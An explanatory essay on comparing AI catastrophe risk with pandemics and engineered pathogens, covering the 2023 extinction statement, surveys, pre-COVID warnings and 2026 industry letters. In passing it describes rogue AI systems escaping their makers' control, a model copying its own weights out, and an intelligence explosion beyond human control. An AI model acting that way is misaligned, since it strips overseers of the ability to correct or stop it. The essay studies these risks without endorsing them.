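# Comparing AI catastrophe risk to pandemics and engineered pathogens

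## What is compared with what, and how to judge the comparison

Since COVID-19, people who argue about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have often compared it to a pandemic. Some do so to warn that AI could kill huge numbers of people, or that governments are again ignoring experts. Others do so to dismiss such warnings, citing pandemic forecasts and restrictions they think were mistaken. In these comparisons, the *source* is the familiar thing people reason from, which is a pandemic or something connected with one. The *target* is the thing they reason about, which is AI and the harm it might do.

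### AI catastrophe risk, pandemics and COVID-19

AI catastrophe risk is the chance that AI systems cause mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction, through misuse, accident or the systems' own conduct. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) traces it to four sources: people who use AI to do harm, competition that pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside the organisations that build them, and "rogue" systems that their makers cannot control. The paper reserves "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. Others use a much lower threshold for "catastrophic", for example more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage in a survey of 272 researchers described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. COVID-19 far exceeded that threshold but came nowhere near being existential, so it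 helps to ask which threshold a speaker means.

Estimates of the odds also differ widely. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports the figures that a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* relied on. Forecasters with strong track records put the chance of human extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.4%, and AI specialists put it at 3%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts it above 10% within the next decade. The two lower figures come from a 2022 forecasting tournament, held before nearly all of today's systems existed, which may explain part of the gap.

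A pandemic is an epidemic that spreads across many countries and infects large numbers of people. It typically starts with zoonotic spillover, when a pathogen jumps from an animal to a human, but a laboratory accident or a deliberate release could also start one. The pathogen must then pass from person to person, with each case causing more than one new case on average (this average is called the reproduction number). If every case leads to two more, the tenth round of infection has about a thousand new cases and the twentieth about a million. Growth slows when people become immune or avoid contact with each other. Until then it can be very fast. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that omicron, a later variant of the COVID-19 virus, infected a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its detection.

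*The Lancet Commission on lessons for the future from the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) gives two death tolls up to 31 May 2022: 6.9 million deaths reported by countries and 17.2 million estimated by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. Anyone comparing AI risk with "the COVID death toll" has to choose between these figures, and the 2nd is about two and a half times the first. Natalia Kanem, who co-chairs the newer *Lancet* commission that Anderson covers, puts the loss at roughly 500 million years of healthy life. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that quarantines and lockdowns caused a global recession, and millions of people still died.

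Nobody has settled where the virus came from. A World Health Organization (WHO) panel of 27 experts concluded in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggests spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. When WHO (2025) announced the report, it still kept every hypothesis open, including a laboratory leak. China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories. The US government favours a laboratory leak, which the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents as the true origin.

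The dispute over COVID-19's origin continued through 2026. IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026) reports that in June Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, released files that she said show Anthony Fauci, formerly the country's top infectious-disease official, influencing intelligence assessments of the origin. Kamb's *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (2026), written for the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, reports that in November a retired CIA officer challenged the official case for withholding further records. Both disputes are about officials and their files, and neither supplies the data that WHO asked China for. Nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, so an argument about AI that assumes either answer rests on an unproven premise.

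### AI as a pandemic, and AI as the cause of one

Audiences confuse two claims. One is that AI is like a pandemic, an analogy that prompts people to apply something they know about disease to AI. The other is that AI could help someone cause a pandemic by helping them design, make or release a pathogen, which is a literal forecast about biology.

The forecast has plenty of support among people who build AI. When Axios privately asked AI leaders which risk worried them most, almost all named a killer pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues give the usual reasoning. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens, and argue that AI assistants could raise the number who have the skills by orders of magnitude. This argument is weakened because it is unclear how much of the difficulty lies in skill. Axios, which calls the scenario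 plausible but not likely, also lists specialised equipment and years of failed experiments among the obstacles to making a truly new pathogen today.

A person can accept the forecast and reject the analogy, or the reverse, because different evidence bears on each. The two also call for different remedies. In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that AI makes real pandemics more likely, though his title could be read as drawing the analogy. He recommends testing wastewater for pathogens and developing vaccines in advance. Wastewater tests might catch an engineered virus early, but they would not help against an AI system that its operators could not shut down.

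Headlines can easily blur the claim that AI is like a plague with the claim that people could use AI to make one. In September 2026, Axios previewed a television interview with the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates under the headline *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"* (Scribner, 2026), which presents AI itself as the cause of death. In the article, Gates describes the weapon he has in mind as "the combination of people with ill intent using the latest AI tools". The subheading of IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates Issues a Chilling Warning* (2026) adds that he wanted safeguards against the misuse of AI in biological research. A reader who saw only the Axios headline could reasonably picture AI as a plague, although the warning was largely about people using AI to make one. Fortune's headline on the same remarks, in Osmonbekov (2026), *'A billion deaths'*, avoids the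 problem by adding "in the wrong hands".

The World Health Summit's launch notice for the newer *Lancet* commission, *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, lists the malicious use of AI and "naturally occurring pandemics" as separate threats, so a plague that someone made with AI's help would count only under the first. The subject here is the analogy between AI risk and pandemics. Forecasts of AI-assisted pandemics are covered where people confuse them with that analogy.

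### Four kinds of comparison

People who compare AI risk to a pandemic may have in mind a death toll, the early months of 2020, a virus, or the rules and plans that governments use against disease. Comparisons to nuclear weapons, the other favourite for AI, vary in the same way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and finds that some draw on the invention of the bomb, others on arms control treaties, and others on the regulation of power stations. Pandemic comparisons fall into four kinds, and a person making one has to show something different for each kind.

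Comparisons of magnitude put AI and pandemics on the same scale of harm. The best-known example is a one-sentence statement of May 2023 that names AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. To defend such a ranking, a speaker needs a common measure, such as deaths or years of healthy life, and a probability and time period for each risk. The harms don't have to come about in the same way. For example, the *Lancet* commission lists both obesity and nuclear war among 17 threats that it expects will each cause the loss of at least a billion years of healthy life by 2100.

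Some people compare AI with pandemics in terms of warnings or timing. They say that experts foresaw a pandemic and governments ignored them, as governments now do with AI, or that today is like February 2020. For the comparison of warnings to work, the warnings about AI must share whatever made the earlier ones credible, and the person making it has to count the alarms that came to nothing as well as the ones that came true. The comparison of timing requires more, because in February 2020 an outbreak was already under way, and epidemiologists could count cases and estimate its growth rate. Someone who puts AI at the same point on the curve has to say what the curve measures.

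Someone making a comparison of mechanism claims that harm from AI arises in the same way as harm from pathogens. Examples are the claims that building more capable AI is a form of gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities), that an AI system acting outside its test environment is a lab leak, or that AI spreads as a virus does. This kind of comparison is the hardest to defend because every step that produces the harm in the pathogen case needs a counterpart in the AI case, and one missing step can invalidate the comparison.

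Policy comparisons propose applying a remedy for disease to AI. Their advocates have to show that the remedy worked against disease, explain why it worked, and show that the same reason applies to AI. Quarantine, for example, works because most infections run their course, and after some days or weeks the patient can no longer infect anyone. Isolating a copy of an AI model may still be sensible, but the isolation has no natural end date because the model does not become harmless with time.

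People often slip from one kind of comparison to another, often from comparing magnitude to comparing policy. Showing that AI could kill as many people as COVID-19 did gives a good reason to do something about AI, but no reason to think that measures that work against a disease would also work on AI.

### A test in three steps

The same test serves for all four kinds:

1. List the features of the source that the argument relies on.
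2. Check whether the target has them.
3. Check whether a known difference between source and target reverses the conclusion.

The list depends on the conclusion, so the conclusion must be stated first. For example, some people say that AI, like a virus, ignores borders to argue that countries must act together, while others say it to argue that rules in any one country are pointless. If the speaker means that national rules are pointless, the argument relies on the three features in the table below. AI appears there twice because it makes a great difference whether a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so that anyone can copy and run them, or keeps them on its own machines.

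| Feature the argument relies on | A virus | A model with published weights | A model on its developer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| It crosses borders without permission | Yes, inside travellers | Yes, as a download | Mostly as an online service, which the developer can cut off |
| It keeps spreading with no further help from where it began | Yes | Yes, as people copy it | No, unless someone steals the weights or the system copies itself out |
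| One country's lapse can hurt the others | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The claim that AI crosses borders like a virus fits published models well because, as Axios notes, anyone can use and adapt them in private, outside any regulatory regime. It fits models that stay with their developers only in part. Even viruses don't always cross borders, since New Zealand kept COVID-19 out for long stretches of 2020 and 2021 by closing its border.

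The argument fails at the third step. Nobody manufactures a natural virus, so no government can stop one at the point of manufacture. But developers train the most capable AI models on large numbers of specialised chips. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues, who argue that governments can control these chips in ways they cannot control data and algorithms, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. A country that hosts the data centres or makes the chips can therefore set rules before a model exists, so its national rules may matter a great deal, contrary to the argument's conclusion. This control is limited, because chips are hard to detect and restricting them cannot recall model weights that are already public.

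The remark would have done better on the test if the speaker had concluded that countries must act together. That conclusion depends only on the bottom row of the table, and the chip supply chain does not reverse it. If anything, governments can use the supply chain to decide where to begin.

The third step also rules out objections that merely point out a difference between AI and pathogens. Every analogy breaks down somewhere, and a difference counts against an argument only if the conclusion depends on it. For example, AI has no genes and doesn't cause fevers, but neither fact is relevant to an argument about borders.

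A comparison that fails the test can still be informative. Working through the borders example showed where AI is easiest to govern, which the slogan had obscured. Hatz's central finding about the nuclear literature is that some uses of the nuclear analogy do not need a close match. Researchers also use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what will not work, and to get a hearing for ambitious proposals. This is her answer to critics, who often reject the analogy because the two technologies differ so much. Her clearest case is the idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check on nuclear material. Many researchers concluded that nobody could monitor software that way, since it is diffuse and changes quickly. Some of them dropped the idea of an agency but kept the logic of controlling a scarce input, and turned to chips as the nearest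 thing AI has to uranium.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this finding. First, Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, and excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, so her sample was likely to show the analogy being useful. Second, the researchers who benefited had time to find out where the analogy fails, whereas someone who hears a comparison once, in a speech or a headline, learns only the similarities.

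Pandemics have one advantage over the atomic bomb as a source of analogies, which is that they recur. Scholars in Hatz's review worry about drawing lessons from a history that happened only once. Influenza alone caused four pandemics between 1918 and 2009, with very different death tolls. Someone who reasons from COVID-19 can therefore check whether the feature they rely on is common to pandemics in general or specific to that one.

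## Ranking AI beside pandemics and nuclear war

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Journalists, politicians and pollsters have repeated it ever since, often changing its meaning.

### How the statement came about

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, initiated the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. He told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that human extinction from AI had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they discussed it. The statement's preamble describes this reluctance more mildly, saying that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It adds that a short text would open up discussion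 and create "common knowledge" of how many experts were concerned.

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, did not sign it because he thought developers in China would carry on regardless. Both men signed the new statement, which did not call for a pause.

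Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories on the day of release. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the two most cited computer scientists along with Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and notes that no leader from Meta had signed. Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, also signed.

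Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said the statement was short because longer ones can lose their core message and "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). He told the *New York Times* that the organisers had not wanted a menu of 30 possible interventions. The signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2023, *Q&A*), so a second sentence could have driven many of them away.

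### Why pandemics and nuclear war, and not climate change

Hendrycks explained the two examples in the press release. He used pandemics to argue for foresight. They "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", he said, and it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI would not catch people off guard. He used nuclear war to argue for cooperation, since countries had worked together to reduce that risk and AI needed the same effort. These comparisons concern warnings and policy and have little to do with how many people each danger might kill, though someone who reads only the sentence would see a ranking.

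Neither the statement's page nor the press release explains why climate change is missing. Readers of the launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), offered guesses. One thought AI is more like nuclear and biological threats than like climate change, because it involves fewer actors and could cause harm abruptly. Another feared that a climate comparison would draw attacks from both left and right in the United States. A third thought many potential signatories would have refused to put AI on a par with climate change.

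There is also a substantive reason to leave out climate change. *Climate change problem profile*, an assessment posted on the same forum, estimates that climate change is less than a tenth as likely to cause extinction as nuclear war or pandemics. Still, "such as" introduces examples, so the "societal-scale risks" could include climate change. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed the statement. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped that it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

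### What the signatories agreed to

The signatories ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority. The priority a risk deserves depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how much anyone can do about it, so two risks can deserve equal priority even if one is much less likely.

Risks with very different probabilities can have similar expected death tolls. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.4% chance of causing human extinction, which is an expected loss of 32 million lives in a population of about 8 billion. Two pandemics as deadly as COVID-19 would kill about 34 million people, using the higher estimate of its toll. A government that was certain of two such pandemics and ranked risks by expected deaths alone would give them and AI roughly equal weight. This comparison leaves out future generations, which would raise the figure for AI, and whether money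 spent on either problem would help.

The statement's wording may not require giving AI equal priority. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polls the public on such questions, notes in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* that people may take "alongside" to mean that AI is as important as the other risks, that it is in roughly the same class, or only that it belongs in a portfolio of risks.

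The signatories also did not specify a mechanism, though some readers thought they had. In a passage quoted by the NonZero Newsletter, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and two co-authors objected that "extinction from AI" implies an autonomous rogue agent and overlooks people who use AI negligently or maliciously. Bova reports in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that Hendrycks took a broader view, and that his list of possible pathways included AI-designed bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. Such a plague would be both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic, so anyone adding up the risks in the statement would need to avoid counting it twice.

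Headline writers turned the shared priority into a shared level of danger. Fortune's headline for *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) described a risk of extinction "on par with pandemics and nuclear warfare". Business Insider used "comparable to nuclear war" for *AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war* (Gendron, 2023), and the Independent used "as bad as nuclear war" for *The real reason companies are warning* (Griffin, 2023). The Center's own press release also put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War" in its headline. AFP stayed closer to the original in Digital Journal's *Doomsday tech* (2026), which says that the signatories wanted the world to take the issue "as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war". Anyone who cites the statement as proof that AI is as dangerous as a pandemic is relying on the headlines, because the statement doesn't make that claim.

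### Extinction or COVID-19?

For most people, the obvious pandemic is COVID-19, which killed about 0.1% of humanity on the reported figures and about 0.2% on the higher estimate. Extinction would kill more than 450 times as many people as even the higher estimate. Listeners who think of COVID-19 may therefore badly underestimate what the signatories fear. Others may conclude that the signatories expect a pandemic to wipe out humanity.

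The sentence can be read both ways. It mentions extinction only in connection with AI, and "societal-scale" is broad enough to include COVID-19. But the word "other" puts extinction from AI in the same category as pandemics, which suggests that they are of similar size. Hendrycks referred to COVID-19 in the press release and to far deadlier engineered pathogens elsewhere, so his comments don't settle the question.

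If the signatories did mean pandemics that could end humanity, pandemics are a weaker example than they seem. A researcher at RAND, a US policy institute, described in Scientific American how a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They did not count anything less than extinction, such as the collapse of society. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause, though not impossible. If an AI system that set out to kill everyone would struggle to do it with pathogens, a natural pandemic is even less likely to kill everyone. However, *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, stresses that the whole subject is deeply uncertain, so any such judgement is shaky.

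The same ambiguity came up in September 2026, when the AI researcher Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could possibly be similarly bad. One answer is that humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. Pandemics end, so mentioning them doesn't help an audience picture a permanent loss. A speaker who keeps the comparison can avoid most of the confusion by saying which pandemic they mean and whether they expect AI to do as much harm or far more.

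### How many people agree

Several surveys have used the Center's exact sentence. The figures for US voters and Harvard undergraduates come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which compares them with its own figures.

| Survey | Who answered | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | US public | 59% (26% disagreed) |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | 70% |
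| Harvard Undergraduate Association, 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | About 40% |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 people at a public talk | 93% before, 96% after |

Rethink Priorities asked a new sample whether they agreed with the sentence and why, then sorted the reasons given by the 31.2% who disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other priorities mattered more, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought that AI was not a threat yet. Smaller groups said that humans would stay in control (8.8%) or pointed to AI's benefits (8.8%). The most common reason came from about 11% of the whole sample.

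Many of the objections were to ranking AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", wrote one respondent, and another called AI "nothing compared to wars or pandemics". Rethink Priorities concludes that comparisons with other major threats might provoke a backlash, but adds that people who object to them may still be worried about AI and support action on it. The survey can't show whether the comparison itself put anyone off, because nobody saw a version without it. Younger dissenters were more likely than older ones to put other priorities first (43.3% against 27.8%). Many respondents named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention.

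Some of the reasons are also out of date. One person thought the danger was remote because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably take down text messages. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems have since shown they can win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters expected. Some people who said "not yet" might answer differently now.

The figures from the Harvard talk are the highest and the least representative of the public. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered questions from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. Overall agreement rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two people, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The audience had chosen to attend a talk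 about extinction, and Soares, the speaker, also co-wrote the study. The before-and-after design measures the effect of the whole event and cannot isolate the effect of the comparison with pandemics.

People who agree with a sentence about AI risk may not think of AI unprompted. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without offering a list. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. Only 9% named AI, fewer than the 25% who named asteroids and other cosmic events. When YouGov gave people a list in 2023, 17% picked AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people find the idea plausible only once someone else raises it, or fear looking silly if they raise it themselves. If so, some of the agreement with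 the sentence comes from its mentioning AI in the first place.

Public worry about AI was high in autumn 2026, although the national polls asked different questions. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives its figure in the title, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. We can't tell from these figures whether agreement with the 2023 sentence has risen, because a person can fear AI without ranking it beside nuclear war. Quinnipiac also found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others, the danger Narayanan thought the sentence obscured, than about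 AI itself threatening humans.

### Objections and replies

Many critics thought the statement distracted people from harm AI was already doing. The linguist Emily Bender said people should worry about what companies were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Meyer pointed to propaganda and bias. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* quotes a critic who objected to putting AI "on the same level as climate change and pandemics", although the statement doesn't mention climate change.

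The Center had anticipated this complaint and said in its press release that addressing present harms was crucial too. Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher quoted in *AI #15* (Mowshowitz, 2023), argued that both camps could campaign together for stricter oversight of AI companies. Her argument is a good reply to the claim that the two concerns conflict in principle, but it doesn't settle whether they compete for attention in practice. Neither side offered evidence on whether work on bias or misinformation had suffered.

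A more cynical objection is that the warning made the signatories' products look good. Meyer observed that the sentence made the technology sound powerful and committed the companies to nothing. Commenters on the launch post cited a newspaper column's argument that heavy regulation suits large firms, because they can afford to comply and newcomers can't. Others replied that most of the signatories were academics with no AI products to sell. One commenter responded by suggesting that professors also benefit if attention moves from problems they could help fix to one where they only have to sign a statement.

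Benthall revived the objection in 2026, noting that extinction was back in the news just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. But he concedes that these fears are old and helped to motivate many of the companies' founders. A financial motive is a reason to give the executives' signatures less weight, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. It also doesn't apply to a professor who, by Krueger's account, risked a career by raising the subject.

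The most direct objection to the comparison is that it makes AI seem more serious by listing it with proven dangers. Pandemics have killed many millions of people and nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, whereas extinction from AI is a forecast. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who respected many of the signatories, called in *Existential Risk?* for a conversation about realistic risks instead. Defenders can answer that extinction from a pandemic or nuclear war is also a forecast, but scientists know how viruses and bombs kill, while the signatories did not agree on how AI would.

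The sentence offers testimony but no argument that could close this gap. Mowshowitz valued it because people kept claiming that only those with no experience of AI feared extinction, and the list of names refutes that claim. The list is strong evidence that many experts were worried in 2023, but its value as evidence of how large the risk is depends on how good their judgement is.

### How people have used the statement since 2023

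Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted *Statement on AI Extinction* in her State of the Union address in September 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it the following month and added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet. His caveat is consistent with the statement, which is about how much priority the risk should get, but fits badly with the headlines about it. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, a signatory says he almost always shows the full text when he speaks to government officials or business leaders.

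The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute with more than 50,000 signatories. The letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe. The newsletter presents the letter as building on the 2023 statement, but the letter makes a demand and doesn't compare AI with anything.

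In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy said in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* that the public had moved on from the risk of extinction. The subject was back by September, when Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. AFP's explainer that month still used the 2023 statement to show how seriously experts take the danger. The Center for AI Safety still hosts the statement, now titled *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

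Krueger goes further than the sentence he initiated. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) argues that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Anyone who accepts this argument can rank AI alongside only those pandemics that could also end humanity.

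## Citing the warnings ignored before COVID-19

People who want governments to act on AI often point out that experts also warned of a pandemic before 2020. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Before 2020, experts warned that a severe pandemic was likely and that the world was not ready for it.
2. Governments did little.
3. The pandemic came and killed millions of people.
4. Experts now warn that AI could cause a catastrophe.
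5. Governments should therefore act on the warnings about AI.

Dan Hendrycks made a short version of this argument when he launched the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, made a longer one in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy discussed AI and pandemics together in *Warnings*, their 2017 book about experts whose warnings are ignored. Bill Gates warned about a pandemic in 2015 and about AI in 2026.

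The fifth step doesn't follow from the first four, because one group of experts being right is little evidence that another group is. The argument needs an extra premise, either that the AI warnings share whatever made the pandemic warnings credible, or that acting on them takes little enough money and effort to be worthwhile even if they are probably wrong. The second step also needs correcting, since governments did quite a lot before 2020 and much of it failed.

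### What experts and officials knew before 2020

In 2015, after Ebola had killed about 10,000 people in West Africa, Gates gave a talk on what a worse disease might do. According to Rev's *Bill Gates TED Talk Transcript from 2015*, he thought a highly infectious virus was more likely than a war to kill over 10 million people in the next few decades. Most Ebola patients are bedridden by the time they can infect anyone, but he worried about a virus whose carriers feel well enough to board a plane. In *How to fight the next epidemic* (Gates, 2015), he added that the big killer would almost certainly not be Ebola, and pointed to airborne diseases such as flu. This describes COVID-19 well, and his figure of 10 million deaths falls between its reported toll and the higher estimate.

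Gates asked for a reserve corps of medical workers, more vaccine research and "germ games", in which officials rehearse an outbreak. He had no exact budget but was sure the cost would be very modest compared with the $3 trillion that the World Bank expected the world to lose in a flu epidemic. He was wrong that the United States had last held germ games in 2001. In *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 74 exercises between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal department. Officials held 12 of them in 2014, the year before his talk.

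One of the last warnings was Crimson Contagion, an exercise that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran in August 2019 with 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists carry a new strain of bird flu home from China, and forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes how HHS was responsible for leading the response but had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay for their help. HHS would have needed more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. The United States could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines itself, and other countries would have been bidding for the same stock.

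Event 201 followed on 18 October 2019. Axios' *What pandemic prep experts have learned from this coronavirus so far* (2020) describes how 15 government and business leaders made decisions during a fictional coronavirus outbreak. The hosts published seven recommendations on 17 January 2020, after the real outbreak had begun. The list from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020), one of the hosts, includes larger stockpiles, more capacity to make vaccines, and keeping travel and trade going during a severe pandemic. New Zealand instead restricted travel and kept COVID-19 out for long stretches, so experts can be right about a danger and still give advice that a government may do well to reject.

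In the same month, the Johns Hopkins centre and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, published the first Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) gives an average score of 40.2 out of 100 and concludes that no country was fully prepared. The United States came first with 83.5.

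### Ignored, or heeded only on paper

Governments mostly ignored the advice that cost money. NTI found that most countries had set aside no money in their national budgets to fill the gaps it identified, and Krakovna notes that most governments did not stock up on medical supplies despite years of warnings about a coronavirus outbreak.

HHS finished the Crimson Contagion report in January 2020, and officials told GAO that the response to COVID-19 had kept them from acting on it. But its findings were not new. GAO examined 19 official reviews of exercises and real outbreaks from the previous decade and found 155 problems that involved more than one department. About two-thirds concerned coordination or information sharing, and these kept recurring throughout the decade even though officials had documented them. GAO did not check which individual problems the agencies had fixed, so the true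 record may be somewhat better.

The United States is the clearest case of a country that heeded the warnings on paper. It had plans, regular exercises and the highest score in the world on the index, yet it responded badly. NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19* explains that the country failed to use the capacity it had. The overall score also hid weaknesses, including a rank of 175th for access to healthcare and a score of zero for public confidence in government.

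Even so, some evidence suggests that preparation helps. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared preparedness scores with death rates in Britain and the larger EU countries. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores reported more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52), but by July 2021 they reported fewer (−0.55). Part of the early pattern may come from better-prepared countries counting their cases and deaths more fully. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for this. After the correction, among countries of similar income, a 10% higher score went with a 13.5% lower infection rate 100 days after the first case.

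If governments ignored the experts' warnings before COVID-19, the lesson for AI is that governments need to listen to experts more. If officials listened and failed anyway, persuading them that AI is dangerous will achieve little unless somebody also has the money and authority to act.

### Clarke and Eddy's test for warnings

Clarke was a White House counter-terrorism chief who had warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001. He and Eddy wanted a way to recognise people who are right about a coming disaster. They call such people Cassandras, after the woman in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. One of their cases is Harry Markopolos, who went to the US financial regulator six times with evidence that Bernie Madoff was running a fraud. Another is Ivor van Heerden, who modelled storm surges and concluded that the New Orleans levees could not withstand a hurricane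 as strong as Katrina.

Clarke explained their scoring system, the "Cassandra coefficient", in an interview with Big Think. It has four parts:

- The person giving the warning is a recognised expert who relies on data, feels a duty to speak up and has usually never predicted a disaster before.
- The decision makers have other plans, don't understand the science, or can't tell whose job it is to act.
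- The issue is complicated, sounds absurd or has never happened before.
- The critics dismiss the warning without showing that the data are wrong, sometimes because an industry pays them to.

In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke adds that a quick way to identify genuine Cassandras is to check whether they give their data to other experts and challenge them to prove it wrong.

Only some of these criteria help to establish whether a warning is true. Busy officials and an absurd-sounding danger could lead people to ignore a warning whether it is true or false. Expertise, data and the quality of the criticism are better evidence, but the scoring is loose. Bayesian Investor (2018), a professional investor's blog, scored the warning about Madoff, which the book counts among its successes, and gave it fairly low priority. It rated other warnings "maybe".

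The book also applies the test to dangers that had not yet arrived. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke lists AI among them, with gene editing, asteroid impacts and antibiotic-resistant disease. The chapter on AI presents the concerns of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself beyond human control. Bayesian Investor thinks the chapter presents these concerns fairly well but points out a serious error. Clarke and Eddy wrote that nearly every relevant expert expected an intelligence explosion within 70 years, but fewer than half did. Because the test relies on expertise, overstating how many experts agreed makes the warning look stronger than it was.

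The book's chapter on pandemics looked prescient within three years. That counts in its favour, though a warning that a pandemic will happen eventually is very likely to come true.

### The AI warnings of 2026

Some of the most prominent warnings of 2026 came from inside the companies building AI. In late July, employees of several of them published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. An early copy has 1,171 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask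 anyone to slow down yet, as *Five Things* (2026), a newsletter on biosecurity and AI, points out.

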